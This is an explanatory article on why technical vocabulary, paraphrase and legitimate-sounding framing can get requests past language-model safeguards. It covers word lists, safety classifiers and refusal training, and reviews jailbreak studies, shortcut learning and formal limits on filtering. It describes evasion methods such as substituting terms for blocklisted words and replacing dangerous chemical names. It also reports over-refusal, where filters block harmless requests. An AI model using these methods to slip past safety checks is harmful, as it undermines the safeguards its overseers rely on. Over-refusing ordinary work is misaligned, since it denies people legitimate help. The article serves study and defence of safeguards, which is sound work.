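# Why technical vocabulary can get past the safety filters of language models

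## What the safeguards check, and what a technical term can change

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting what is likely to come next, one piece at a time. Companies offer these models to the public as chatbots and to other firms as components for their products. Most of these companies do not want their models to answer every request, so they use safeguards, which are mechanisms meant to stop a model from giving unwanted content. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give such content despite its safeguards.

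Safeguards can also refuse a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one, which researchers call over-refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a programmer who asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program written in Python. Jailbreaks and over-refusals can both occur when a safeguard relies on a surface cue, a feature of wording that does not determine meaning or intent. A safeguard that reacts to the word "kill" will wrongly stop the programmer, and it may miss a harmful request that avoids such words. Specialist vocabulary matters here because it lets a writer change the wording of a request a great deal while changing its meaning only a little.

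### Where the safeguards sit

Word lists, safety classifiers and refusal training are the safeguards most relevant to this subject. A harmless example helps distinguish them. Suppose a ski resort puts a chatbot on its website and, for commercial reasons, does not want it to discuss climate change.

The resort's simplest option is a word list, a safeguard that blocks text containing listed words or phrases. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells one. According to AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations*, a customer can enter up to 10,000 items of at most three words each, and the filter looks for exact matches. It can check the user's message before the model receives it, the model's reply before the user receives it, or both. The resort would enter "climate change", and the filter would then block every message containing those two words in that order,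 including a complaint that the website doesn't mention climate change. It would let through a question about "global warming" unless the resort had listed that phrase too.

A safety classifier is a separate model that scores inputs or outputs as acceptable or not. Its developers train it on labelled examples so that it can score new text. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes a set of classifiers that run on both the user's message and the reply in the company's Azure OpenAI service. The main ones cover hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and they sort text into four severity levels from "safe" to "high". If a message scores at a level that the service filters, the sender gets an error and no answer. If the reply does, the service withholds it, or stops partway if it is already sending the reply in segments. Microsoft's default settings include both classifiers and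 blocklists.

A classifier that checks only the model's reply can miss a reply that makes sense only next to the question. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a paper from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes how attackers got models to replace the names of dangerous chemicals with harmless-sounding words, so that the reply looked innocent on its own. Anthropic responded with an "exchange" classifier, which scores the reply together with the message that prompted it. It also added a first check that takes little compute and examines the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while it processes a text. A substituted word that gets past a classifier of replies may therefore fail against one that covers the whole exchange.

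In refusal training, developers train the language model itself to decline certain requests. The model takes in the conversation and writes the refusal as its reply, so this safeguard is not a separate step between message and reply. Developers do not always train the model to refuse outright. A model trained for the ski resort might answer a climate question by politely changing the subject. OpenAI reports that its GPT-6 Astra model improved both at responding safely to unsafe requests and at avoiding unnecessary refusals of harmless ones.

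Large developers stack these layers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists trained refusals, classifiers and offline detection of misuse, and acknowledges that the extra checks can sometimes stop legitimate work. With several layers in place, users find it hard to tell which one stopped a request. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) reports the refusals at each layer separately. The study placed an external filter, Jev, in front of a language model and tested the combination on harmless prompts that sound unsafe. In one configuration, Jev blocked 24 of these prompts before they reached the model, and the model itself declined another three, so most of the over-refusal came from the filter rather than the model's own training.

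### The Four-Checkpoint Framework

Dhahbi and Thimmaraju (2026), in *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses*, propose a way to sort safeguards. They separate checks on the input from checks on the output, and checks on literal wording from checks on intent. Crossing the two distinctions gives four checkpoints. For the ski resort they would look like this:

| | Literal wording | Intent |
|---|---|---|
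| Input | Does the message contain "climate change"? | Is the customer asking about climate change, in whatever words? |
| Output | Does the reply contain "climate change"? | Would the reply inform the customer about climate change, in whatever words? |

A word list belongs in the column for literal wording. Developers intend their classifiers to belong in the column for intent, but a classifier that relies on surface cues behaves partly like a very long word list. Refusal training does not fit neatly into any column. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju acknowledge that training influences every stage of their pipeline at once, so they call the pipeline a useful abstraction.

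They tested the scheme on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, commercial models since overtaken by newer ones. Starting from 81 harmful requests, they applied 13 kinds of rewriting, each aimed at one checkpoint, for 3,312 test cases in all. The usual measure in such work is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that a study's judge counts as having got past the safeguards. The judge can be a person, a program that searches replies for certain phrases, or another language model. Here it was Claude Sonnet 4, one of the models tested, which agreed with manual labels on 91 of 100 sampled replies.

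The measured success rate depends heavily on how partial compliance is counted. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju had the judge grade each reply from 0 (full refusal) to 3 (full compliance). Their binary rate, which counts only the 3s as successes, is 22.6%. Their weighted rate for the same replies is 52.7%. It divides each grade by three and takes the average, so a reply with most of the requested information counts as two thirds of a success.

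Comparisons between studies are even less reliable. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons of attack success rates do not support the conclusions drawn from them. Two studies may start from different sets of requests or apply different criteria of success. One may judge a single reply per request while another generates many and judges the most promising. The judges also make mistakes, sometimes because they respond to wording rather than meaning. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, a keyword-based refusal detector counted a good answer to a question about pineapples joining political parties as a refusal. The most reliable figures are differences within one study, where the requests and the judge stay the same and only the wording changes.

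In the Four-Checkpoint study, replacing explicit words with indirect ones raised the weighted rate modestly, from 7% to 16% for GPT-5, from 7% to 15% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 21% to 34% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Placing the request in a legitimate-sounding setting raised the rates much more, to 62%, 45% and 72% respectively. On the binary measure, however, this setting raised Claude Sonnet 4's rate only from 2% to 3%, because the model nearly always withheld something.

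Requests with disguised spellings succeeded slightly less often than plain requests, so something in these systems evidently recognised them despite the spelling. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju credit strong literal checks on the input, which seems doubtful because an exact-match word list would have let the altered spellings through. The rewritings aimed at the output succeeded most often, but they also contained the legitimate-sounding framing, so their success is not clear evidence of weak output checks. The researchers saw only the replies and had to infer which checkpoint had failed from which rewriting worked.

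### What a technical term can change

Technical vocabulary can replace a word on a blocklist, change the register of a whole text, or introduce a term that the checker fails to interpret. Safeguards differ in how vulnerable they are to each.

Replacement is the easiest to follow. A customer of the ski resort who cannot ask about "climate change" might ask about "radiative forcing". This is a technical substitute, a specialist term used in place of a plainer one for the same or a closely related thing. Radiative forcing is a cause of climate change rather than a synonym for it. It is a change, brought about by some outside influence, in the difference between the energy the Earth receives from the sun and the energy it loses to space. When carbon dioxide builds up in the atmosphere, for example, less heat escapes and the surface warms. How much it warms depends on feedbacks, such as the loss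 of ice that used to reflect sunlight.

The substitute works completely against the resort's word list because the two phrases have no words in common. (Officials have screened human writing on climate research for the words "climate change".) It doesn't need to be technical, since "warmer winters" would pass the same list. The substitute also changes the question slightly. A question about radiative forcing is about what drives the warming, so the customer may get a different answer. Anyone who tests substitutes has to check that the meaning stayed the same, because otherwise the safeguard may have responded to a different request.

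A classifier or language model converts text into an embedding, a list of numbers, rather than just comparing strings of letters. Texts used in similar ways get similar embeddings. "Radiative forcing" and "climate change" appear in the same articles, often in the same paragraphs, so their embeddings are probably similar. A classifier trained on plain-language text about the climate therefore has some chance of catching the specialist term, even if its training examples didn't include that term.

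Register is a property of the whole text. If a customer wrote to the resort in the impersonal prose of a journal article but used the words "climate change", the word list would still block the message. A change of style can help a message get past a safeguard only if the safeguard has learned to associate style with harmlessness. Technical register often appears with field context, meaning surrounding text that places a request within a discipline, but either can occur without the other. For example, a stiff message full of jargon may not state any discipline or purpose, while a writer can mention in everyday English that they teach geography.

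Finally, the checker may be unable to interpret the term. A classifier is often much smaller than the model it guards. Its training data may have included "radiative forcing" only rarely, or never in an example labelled as climate talk, while the model behind it can explain the term at length. This gap matters because if the model could not interpret the term either, the message would pass the classifier but produce a useless answer. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) provides some evidence of such gaps. It reports that a moderation classifier from OpenAI, used as an input filter, blocked only 46% of harmful medical queries, and attributes this to thin coverage of disguised medical requests in the classifier's training data. But much of that disguise lay in how the queries were framed, so unfamiliar terms can account for only part of the misses.

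"Quantum entanglement" is a weaker example than "radiative forcing". It names a phenomenon in which particles share a state, so that nobody can fully describe one without the others, even when they are far apart. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists the built-in content categories as hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct and attacks on the prompt. Microsoft's categories of harmful content do not include physics or climate science either. Customers can forbid other topics, as the ski resort did, but hardly any have a reason to forbid quantum physics, so the phrase does not replace a forbidden plain word. Adding it to a request about something else can at most change the register, by making the text sound more like physics. There is no known study in which either term defeated a model's safeguards.

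Studies of technical vocabulary often don't separate the mechanisms. Rewriting a request in technical language removes the plain words, makes the style more formal and introduces rarer terms at once. If the model then answers more often, the experimenter can't tell which change was responsible. SORRY-Bench, a set of tests for refusal, found that technical terms make models more likely to comply, but this finding has the same limitation.

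Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, come closer to separating the effects. They tested eight language models with no external filter, so the refusals came from the models themselves. In harmless prompts that a model tended to refuse, they replaced one word with a synonym that had no association with harm, and had an independent judge confirm that the meaning was preserved. The refusal rate fell by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model, while replacing an unimportant word changed it by at most 2 points. A single word can therefore affect the refusals a model learned in training as well as filters based on word lists, and the synonyms did not have to be technical.

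In another experiment, on one of the eight models, Zhang and colleagues added a single word to the end of each request. Words that name a literary style lowered refusals by about 19 points on harmful prompts and 30 points on harmless ones that the model had been declining. Words they hand-picked to suggest a professional or educational purpose produced no reliable drop. This is weak evidence against the idea that specialist language succeeds merely by sounding respectable, because adding one word is very different from writing a whole request in technical language, and the model was small, with about four billion parameters.

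## Theory: four explanations and what each predicts

A safeguard can block a plainly worded request but allow a technical version of it for at least four reasons. The checker, the classifier or trained model that makes the decision, may not know the technical term. It may know the term but have learned to react to blunt wording, which the technical version lacks. It may have learned to associate technical prose with legitimate work. Or the request may be acceptable from some people but not others, so the checker can't tell from the text alone whether it should be answered. Several of these explanations can apply to one system, but they make different predictions about which rewordings should work and whether a better checker would help.

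### Mismatched generalization and competing objectives

Much of the theory goes back to Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), who asked in *Jailbroken* why models still gave harmful answers after being trained not to. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict text from a very large and varied collection. Developers then train it to follow instructions and to refuse some of them, using far fewer examples. *Mismatched generalization* occurs when a request falls within the range of the pretraining but outside the range of the refusal examples. The model understands the request but has not been trained to refuse anything of that kind, so it answers. Most of the paper's examples are codes and ciphers, but it also mentions replacing sensitive words with synonyms, which is close to what a technical substitute does.

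*Competing objectives* are a separate problem. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse some requests, and these aims can conflict. Someone can word a request so that refusing it would go strongly against the first two aims. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) counts stating a purpose such as research or education as a case of this, because the stated purpose strengthens the model's tendency to be helpful.

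Wei and colleagues tested 30 jailbreak methods on models that are now several generations old, including GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. For each of 32 harmful requests, at least one method worked on each of those two models. They also altered two methods in ways that should have weakened them if competing objectives explained their success. GPT-4's compliance rate fell from 22% to 6% with one and from 25% to zero with the other. But none of the 30 methods isolated synonyms or technical terms, so applying mismatched generalization to jargon is an extrapolation. The researchers also had no access to the companies' training data and could confirm their ideas only indirectly. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the reasons for such failures as "insufficiently understood".

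Wei and colleagues also argued that larger models would not solve the problem, because a model's abilities can grow faster than the coverage of its refusal training. For example, GPT-4 could read requests in a common computer encoding that GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not read, and it answered some encoded requests that it refused in plain English. They concluded that safeguards may need to be about as sophisticated as the model they protect, which they call safety-capability parity.

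When a filter misses a request because it doesn't know a term or because it relies on blunt wording, the failure is a form of mismatched generalization. The association between technical prose and legitimate work partly reflects competing objectives, but only in the language model itself, because nobody trains a separate classifier to be helpful. Neither mismatched generalization nor competing objectives explains cases where a request's acceptability depends on who sends it.

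### A toy filter

Suppose the ski resort replaces its word list with a simple classifier. The numbers here are invented. The word "climate" has a weight of 2.1, "warming" has a weight of 1.7, and every other word has a weight of 0, including words that never appeared in the training data. The filter adds the weights of the words in a message to a starting value, or bias, of −1.5 to get a score *s*. It converts *s* into a probability that the message is about climate change, using the formula 1 / (1 + e^−s), and blocks the message if the probability is above 0.5.

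| Message | Score | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is climate warming shortening the ski season? | 2.3 | 0.91 | Blocked |
| Is radiative forcing shortening the ski season? | −1.5 | 0.18 | Passed |
| Are the winters here getting milder? | −1.5 | 0.18 | Passed |
| Do you sell warming gel for sore knees? | 0.2 | 0.55 | Blocked |

As with the word list, everyday words can get past this filter as easily as technical ones. It also blocks harmless messages, such as one from a customer with sore knees.

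Training sets the weights. After each labelled example, it changes the weight of every word in the message in proportion to the filter's error, which is the correct answer (1 for climate change, 0 for anything else) minus the filter's probability. A word that never appears in training keeps its weight of 0, and the weight of a word that appears only next to stronger cues stays close to 0. Suppose "radiative" first appears late in training, in a message that also contains "climate" and "warming". The filter already gives that message a probability of 0.91, so the error is only 0.09. At the start of training, when the weights and bias were all 0, the error would have been 0.5, so "radiative" gains less than a fifth of the weight it would have gained then.

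Modern classifiers usually work on embeddings rather than word counts, which narrows the gap. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an embedding has just two numbers, one for how close a text is to the subject of climate and one for how much it reads like physics. (Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, few of which have such a clear meaning.) The plain question gets 0.9 for climate and 0.1 for physics, and the question about radiative forcing gets 0.6 and 0.8. If the filter multiplies the climate number by 4, ignores the physics number and subtracts 2, the scores are 1.6 and 0.4. These give probabilities of 0.83 and 0.60, and the filter blocks both questions. The embeddings come from a separate model, which learned from far more text than the filter's labelled examples.

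The filter can still miss the question. If the term was rare in the embedding model's training data, the model might give the question a climate number of 0.4 instead of 0.6, and the score would be −0.4. Or the embedding might be accurate, but the filter might have been trained on many harmless physics questions and learned to subtract the physics number as well. The score would then be 2.4 − 0.8 − 2, which is also −0.4. In both cases the probability is 0.40 and the question passes. Someone who sees only the verdict cannot tell whether the embedding model represented the term poorly or the filter had learned to treat physics as a sign of harmlessness.

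### The checker does not know the term

Language models learn common facts much better than rare ones. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured this with trivia questions. For each question, they counted the documents in a model's training data that mentioned both the question's subject and its answer. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

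Models seem to do worse on questions about rare facts because they saw fewer relevant documents in training, not because the questions are harder. Human annotators did best on the questions with the fewest documents. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a selection of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents and hardly at all on those that had few.

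*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reviews the likely reasons models learn rare facts poorly. Each time a fact appears in training, it changes the model's parameters slightly. A rare fact produces few changes, and later text tends to overwrite them. Models also read text in fragments called tokens. A common English word is often a single token, while a rare term is usually split into several, which makes it harder to learn as a unit.

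If jargon gets through because the checker can't interpret it, rarer terms should get through more often, until they are so rare that the model it protects can't interpret them either. The effect should also be smaller in more capable checkers. Kandpal and colleagues found that the largest BLOOM model was more than four times as accurate as the smallest, even on questions with over 100,000 relevant documents, so a small checker may lack much of the knowledge a large model has. However, BLOOM is an old model, and a classifier only has to recognise a subject, which is easier than recalling an answer.

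This explanation also assumes that the checker lets unfamiliar text through. The toy filter does so because its bias is negative. With a positive bias, it would block every message made up of unfamiliar words. Contrary to this assumption, Badhe and colleagues cite studies in which heavily instruction-trained models refused obscure but harmless questions. Unfamiliar terms could therefore help some requests get through and cause others to be refused.

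More direct evidence comes from *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which presents a test of safety classifiers built from financial, medical and legal material. One example uses "haircut", which in finance means a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk. The word is common but this meaning is rare, so counting how often a word appears can understate how unfamiliar its meaning is to a classifier.

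They report F1 scores, which are high only if a classifier catches most of the harmful prompts and raises few false alarms. Three older moderation tools, Detoxify, Perspective and OpenAI's moderation service, scored 0.5% or less. WildGuard, a newer classifier with seven billion parameters, scored 84.4%. The researchers' own classifier, which is the same size and was trained on specialist examples, scored 93.3%.

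The near-zero scores are weaker evidence than they look. The same three tools scored only 5% to 10% on HarmBench, a general set of harmful requests, so specialist vocabulary cannot be the main reason they did badly. The fairest comparison is between the researchers' classifier trained with and without the specialist examples. Without them, it scored 85.3%, 8 percentage points lower. But the specialist examples probably taught it about new kinds of harm as well as new terms, so vocabulary may account for only part of those 8 points.

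Choi and colleagues also give some reason to doubt that size alone makes a checker better at jargon. ShieldGemma, with nine billion parameters, scored 17.3%, far below the smaller WildGuard. Most of the classifiers compared are similar in size, so the study is a poor test of whether a much larger checker would do better.

### The checker learned surface cues

A checker can have learned what a technical term means and still miss it if it learned to react mainly to blunt wording. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) describes how this could happen in refusal training. It writes a prompt as X = (C, S), where C is the content that makes the prompt harmful or harmless and S is a collection of surface cues, such as sensitive keywords. In the training data, the cues tend to occur with refusals, and they are easier to learn than C. Once the model can predict from S when to refuse, its remaining error is too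 small to teach it much about C. The same effect limited what the toy filter learned about "radiative". The paper presents this as an intuitive explanation of its results, not a proof.

This explanation predicts that a paraphrase in everyday words will get through as easily as one with rare terms, because only the absence of the cue matters. It also predicts that a checker will stop harmless text that contains the cue.

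Good evidence supports the second of these for classifiers with narrow training. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on the internal representations of language models, which carry much more information than word counts. Each classifier learned from one set of harmful requests and one set of harmless text. The classifiers were right at least 98% of the time on new examples from the same sets, but they recognised between 0% and 43% of harmful requests from other sets. A simpler classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well on the original sets, usually exceeding 95% accuracy.

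The researchers then replaced the harmful content of the requests with something harmless but kept the sentence structure. The classifiers correctly labelled only 8% to 37% of these texts as harmless. When the researchers also changed the structure by paraphrasing, the classifiers labelled 83% to 100% as harmless. They wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions with alarming words, such as the one about killing a Python process. The experiment shows that Wang and colleagues' classifiers relied on sentence patterns as well as vocabulary, and a technical register changes both. It also shows that rich representations alone do not make a classifier respond to meaning. Commercial classifiers learn from more varied examples and probably depend less on vocabulary and sentence patterns.

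*Guarding the Meaning* (2025) tested six safety classifiers from three families and found that paraphrases with the same meaning reversed between 36% and 75% of confident "unsafe" verdicts, but fewer than 1% of confident "safe" ones. In one family, the larger classifier changed its "unsafe" verdicts more often than the smaller one. The rates for "unsafe" verdicts include round figures such as 50%, 60% and 75%, so they may be based on a small number of texts.

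*Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) found almost no such effect. It tested classifiers that monitor AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools). The classifiers caught the same share of harmful cases after six kinds of English paraphrase, including terse and politely wordy versions, in every combination but one, where the share fell by 1.3 percentage points. For most of the classifiers, how far the new wording was from the old also made no difference.

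These findings are compatible if the cue that checkers rely on is how explicitly a request states its aim. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) found that all seven monitors he tested flagged fewer requests when the same aim was stated less explicitly. A paraphrase that is only shorter or more polite may leave the aim just as obvious. The narrower prediction is then that rewording should get a request past a checker when it removes the cue the checker relies on, and not otherwise. Technical terms often make an aim less obvious to a general reader, so they could remove this cue even if they were neither rare nor respectable-sounding.

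### Technical prose looks like legitimate work

Suppose a school has a chatbot that gives full worked solutions to teachers but not to pupils, who should do their own homework. The chatbot cannot check who is asking. Teachers use professional terms such as "formative assessment" in 40% of their requests, and pupils use them in 2% (these numbers are also invented). Out of 200 requests, half from each group, 42 contain such terms, and only 2 of those 42, or about 5%, come from pupils. A checker that learns to treat the terms as a sign of a teacher has therefore learned a real correlation.

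This stops being true if pupils notice it and start to use professional terms as often as teachers do. Half of the requests with those terms will then come from pupils, but the checker will go on treating them as it did before. This is distribution shift, a difference between the examples a system was trained on and the inputs it receives. It is awkward for a safeguard because users can cause the shift themselves by changing how they write.

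If this explanation is right, familiar jargon should work at least as well as rare jargon, because the checker has to recognise the jargon for it to have an effect. The effect should also be strongest within the jargon's own field. "Formative assessment" suggests a teacher in a request for a worked solution but not in a request for tax advice. Similarly, "quantum entanglement" should do little to help a request get past the checker if the request is not about physics. A more capable checker would not necessarily do better, since it might recognise and respond to the conventions of more fields. Zhang and colleagues' experiment found no reliable effect from single professional-sounding words, which counts slightly against this explanation.

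*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) offers some indirect support. Many systems look up documents and place them next to the user's question before a model answers. When the documents were harmless Wikipedia pages, safety classifiers chose "safe" more often, so they raised fewer false alarms on harmless questions but missed more harmful content. However, the pages are closer to field context than to technical register. They may also have diluted the harmful questions, since a question makes up a smaller part of a long text than of a short one.

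Karne's training experiments show more directly how such an association could form. When he added many harmless examples in an indirect style to a classifier's training data, the classifier learned to discount that style in harmful requests too. He concludes that any style that appears under only one label becomes a shortcut. He tested only indirectness, but the same could happen with technical prose if nearly all the technical examples in a training set were harmless. A developer who adds scientific questions to reduce over-refusal might produce such a set by accident.

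### The same question from different people

A teacher and a pupil can send the school's chatbot the same sentence. A filter that checks only the sentence must give both the same verdict, so it will be wrong about one of them. If *q* is the probability that a given sentence comes from a pupil, passing it is wrong with probability *q* and blocking it is wrong with probability 1 − *q*. The filter's lowest possible error rate is the smaller of the two. For the sentences with professional terms in the example, that is about 5% before pupils learn to use those terms and 50% afterwards. However well the filter interprets the sentence, lowering this minimum requires outside information, such as a staff login.

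On its own, this does not explain why a technical version gets through when a plain one fails. If nobody can tell from the text who is asking, changing the wording should not matter. It matters only if the checker treats professional wording as evidence about the person, which brings back the association with legitimate work. This explanation does predict that even very capable checkers will keep making mistakes, both allowing harmful requests and refusing legitimate ones. For example, security staff who defend computer networks get refusals when they ask questions that an attacker might also ask.

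Current models do not seem to have reached this limit yet. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) uses sets of prompts that keep the task the same but vary the intent from harmless to dual-use (useful for good or bad ends) to malicious, and reports that minor paraphrases can change models' behaviour. A checker limited only by uncertainty about the asker would not be affected by such paraphrases, so some of what looks like a judgement about intent must be a reaction to wording.

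OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) argues that refusal training is brittle because it centres on the intent implied in the prompt, which users can conceal. The company has therefore trained models, starting with GPT-5, to focus more on whether the reply would be safe. The school's chatbot could do something similar by giving everyone a hint instead of a full solution. Teachers would get less than they wanted, but the chatbot would no longer have to guess who was asking. In principle, judging the reply also makes wording less important, since a plain request and a technical one that lead to the same answer should get the same treatment.

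### Telling the explanations apart

An experiment could separate these explanations by comparing a blunt request with several rewordings that keep its meaning. The table shows how each rewording should do against the same checker, compared with the blunt original, and whether a more capable checker should catch more of the rewordings.

| Explanation | Everyday paraphrase | Familiar technical term | Rare technical term | More capable checker |
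|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker does not know the term | No better | Little better | Much better | Catches more |
| Checker learned surface cues | Better, if it removes the cue | Better, if it removes the cue | Better, if it removes the cue | Catches more only if its training examples are more varied |
| Technical prose looks legitimate | No better | Better, mainly in its own field | Better only if the checker recognises the field | May catch no more |
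| Acceptability depends on the asker | No better | No better | No better | Cannot catch more from the text alone |

Three of the four explanations can predict the same result in a study that compares only a blunt original with a version full of rare terms. An everyday paraphrase is the most useful addition, because it should succeed only if the checker relies on surface cues. A familiar technical term then helps to show whether the checker fails to recognise rare terms or associates technical language with legitimate work. In a system with several safeguards, the explanation may differ between layers. A small classifier might fail to recognise a term that the main model recognises easily, while the main model lets the request through because it reads like a professional's work.

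### Formal limits on filtering

Two papers prove that some kinds of filtering are impossible under certain assumptions. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) first considers filters that must judge a computer program by what it does. It applies Rice's theorem, under which no general procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. The theorem assumes a computer with unlimited memory, and the researchers acknowledge that it does not strictly apply to real machines. It also covers only programs, not ordinary questions.

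Glukhov and colleagues' other main result concerns filters that judge a model's replies by their meaning. It is more realistic because it applies to replies of limited length. The proof assumes that the model can carry out any reversible transformation of its text that the user describes, and that the user may know how to reverse a transformation that the filter has no information about. It also assumes that a forbidden text is still forbidden after it is transformed if the recipient can reverse the transformation. Any innocent-looking reply could then be a transformed forbidden one. A filter that never lets a forbidden text through would have to block everything, so the only consistent policies are to allow every reply or none. The researchers note that real models may not carry out such instructions reliably, although models with access to programming tools come closer.

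The main theorem in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) covers filters on the user's prompt that run much faster than the model and cannot see its internal workings. For some models, no such filter can tell certain harmful prompts from innocent ones. The proof requires innocent prompts to be varied and relies on time-lock puzzles, which are problems that someone can set quickly but nobody can solve without a certain amount of computing time. A related theorem describes cases in which no efficient filter on the replies works, even one that runs for longer than the model.

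The theorem about prompts proves that such models exist, but not that any model now in use is one of them. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model they construct may behave in a "contrived" way, but reply that weaknesses that looked contrived in cryptography have often led to real attacks later. Their result fits with Wei and colleagues' argument that a safeguard should be about as capable as the model it protects, because the theorem assumes that the filter has much less computing time than the model. The theorem doesn't cover a checker that shares the model's abilities or reads its internal activations.

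Neither paper shows how often ordinary jargon gets past a filter. Both deal with the worst case, in which the filter cannot undo a disguise because it lacks the key or the time. Technical vocabulary, by contrast, is public. "Radiative forcing" appears in textbooks and encyclopedias, and even a small classifier can learn what it refers to from a few labelled examples or a glossary. No program can detect all malicious software either, yet antivirus programs still catch a good deal of it. How often jargon succeeds depends on which terms people use and what a particular filter has learned, and a proof cannot establish either.

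## Controlled experiments: changing the wording and counting refusals

To measure how often technical wording gets past a particular safeguard, researchers usually send a model the same requests in plain and technical wording and compare how often it refuses each version. If only the wording differs, the gap between the two refusal rates is the effect of the wording. But rewording a request can also make it longer, more polite or vaguer, and any of these changes might affect the model's answer. A good experiment therefore includes controls, which are extra versions of the request that make only some of these changes.

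### Sentence patterns from another subject

Technical prose has its own sentence structures as well as its own vocabulary. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) examined whether language models use sentence structure as a clue to a text's subject. They define structure as a sequence of parts of speech, so "Where is Paris located?" and "Whereabouts is Paris situated?" have the same structure, while "Can you tell me where to find Paris?" has a different one.

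They first trained OLMo-2, a family of open models, on 21,606 examples made from facts in Wikipedia. Each type of fact, such as the country a place belongs to or the genre of a work, had its own sentence pattern. The trained models completed 92% to 94% of the facts correctly when a test sentence used the usual wording for that type of fact, but only 40% to 51% when it used the wording of another type. Accuracy stayed at 90% to 93% when the researchers replaced key words with their opposites, even though the sentences no longer had the right meaning. It fell to between 13% and 24% when they filled the same patterns with random words. The models relied heavily on structure, but they still needed words that made some sense.

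Shaib and colleagues then tested whether this habit affects refusals. They sent 1,000 harmful requests from WildJailbreak, a public collection, to the seven-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2, which refused 40%. They then added a phrase before or after each unchanged request. Some phrases came from exercises in step-by-step reasoning, a part of the training data that contains no refusals, and others from maths problems. With the reasoning phrase in front, the refusal rate fell to 2.5%.

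To test whether the sentence pattern caused this, the researchers made four other versions of each phrase. Three keep the pattern. Of these, the synonym version has roughly the same meaning, the antonym version has the opposite meaning, and the random version has no meaning. The fourth, a paraphrase, keeps the meaning but changes the pattern. The table gives the refusal rate for each version. For comparison, the rate for the requests alone was 40%.

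| Version of the added phrase | Reasoning phrase before | Reasoning phrase after | Maths phrase before | Maths phrase after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 2.5% | 12.9% | 48.1% | 65.2% |
| Synonyms | 35.7% | 38.2% | 25.1% | 66.2% |
| Antonyms | 19.5% | 25.9% | 18.9% | 49.4% |
| Random words | 21.5% | 54.9% | 44.9% | 50.5% |
| Paraphrase | 34.9% | 27.1% | 54.5% | 78.5% |

Most of the drop to 2.5% seems to depend on the exact words rather than the sentence pattern. The synonym version kept the pattern but lowered the refusal rate only to 35.7%, no better than the paraphrase, which used a different pattern. The model may have learned the original words as a phrase that comes before an ordinary exercise. The phrase is also an instruction, so the model may sometimes have followed it and ignored the harmful request. Shaib and colleagues point out that a reply can be harmless without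 being a refusal.

The maths phrases raised the refusal rate in eight of the ten conditions, although the paper says they lowered it less severely than the reasoning phrases did. Maths is a technical subject, so this result fits poorly with the idea that a technical setting makes a request look respectable. The study gives good evidence that irrelevant text around a request can greatly change how often a small model refuses, but much weaker evidence that sentence structure is the reason. The phrases also contained no specialist terms for the subject of the request. The researchers tried the method on GPT-4o-mini too, but they show individual replies, not refusal rates.

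### Requests rewritten in technical terms

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) tested this more directly in *SORRY-Bench* by changing the wording of requests. They collected 440 requests on 44 topics, ranging from fraud to legal advice, and rewrote each one in 20 ways. One rewriting used technical terms, while others used slang, an uncommon dialect, misspellings or another language. They tested eight models on every version. To judge the replies, they trained a small language model on human labels, and it counted a reply as compliance if the reply gave substantial help. The judge's agreement with human labels was 0.81 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

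The table shows how often each model complied with the original requests and how many percentage points this rate rose or fell after three of the rewritings.

| Model | Original requests | Technical terms | Slang | Uncommon dialect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | +19 | +12 | +14 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16% | +15 | +3 | +6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 35% | +10 | +9 | +10 |
| Llama 3 8B | 22% | +10 | +5 | +3 |
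| Gemma 7B | 18% | +17 | −4 | −4 |
| Vicuna 7B | 35% | +13 | −4 | −1 |
| Mistral 7B | 67% | +16 | −11 | 0 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 68% | +8 | 0 | +12 |

Technical terms raised compliance in all eight models. Each model answered each request only once, so chance could shift one model's compliance rate by several points, but it is unlikely to explain increases this large in all eight.

The columns for slang and dialect show what happens when the wording changes without becoming technical. In GPT-4o, both raised compliance by more than half as much as technical terms did. In Llama 3 70B, there was almost no difference between the three. For these two models, much of the effect may come from removing the original blunt wording, as the surface-cue explanation predicts. Gemma, Vicuna and Mistral fit that explanation less well, because they complied more when requests used technical terms but no more,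 or slightly less, when requests used slang or dialect. Slang is an imperfect control because it can sound aggressive and a small model may not understand it, in which case the model's useless reply counts as a refusal.

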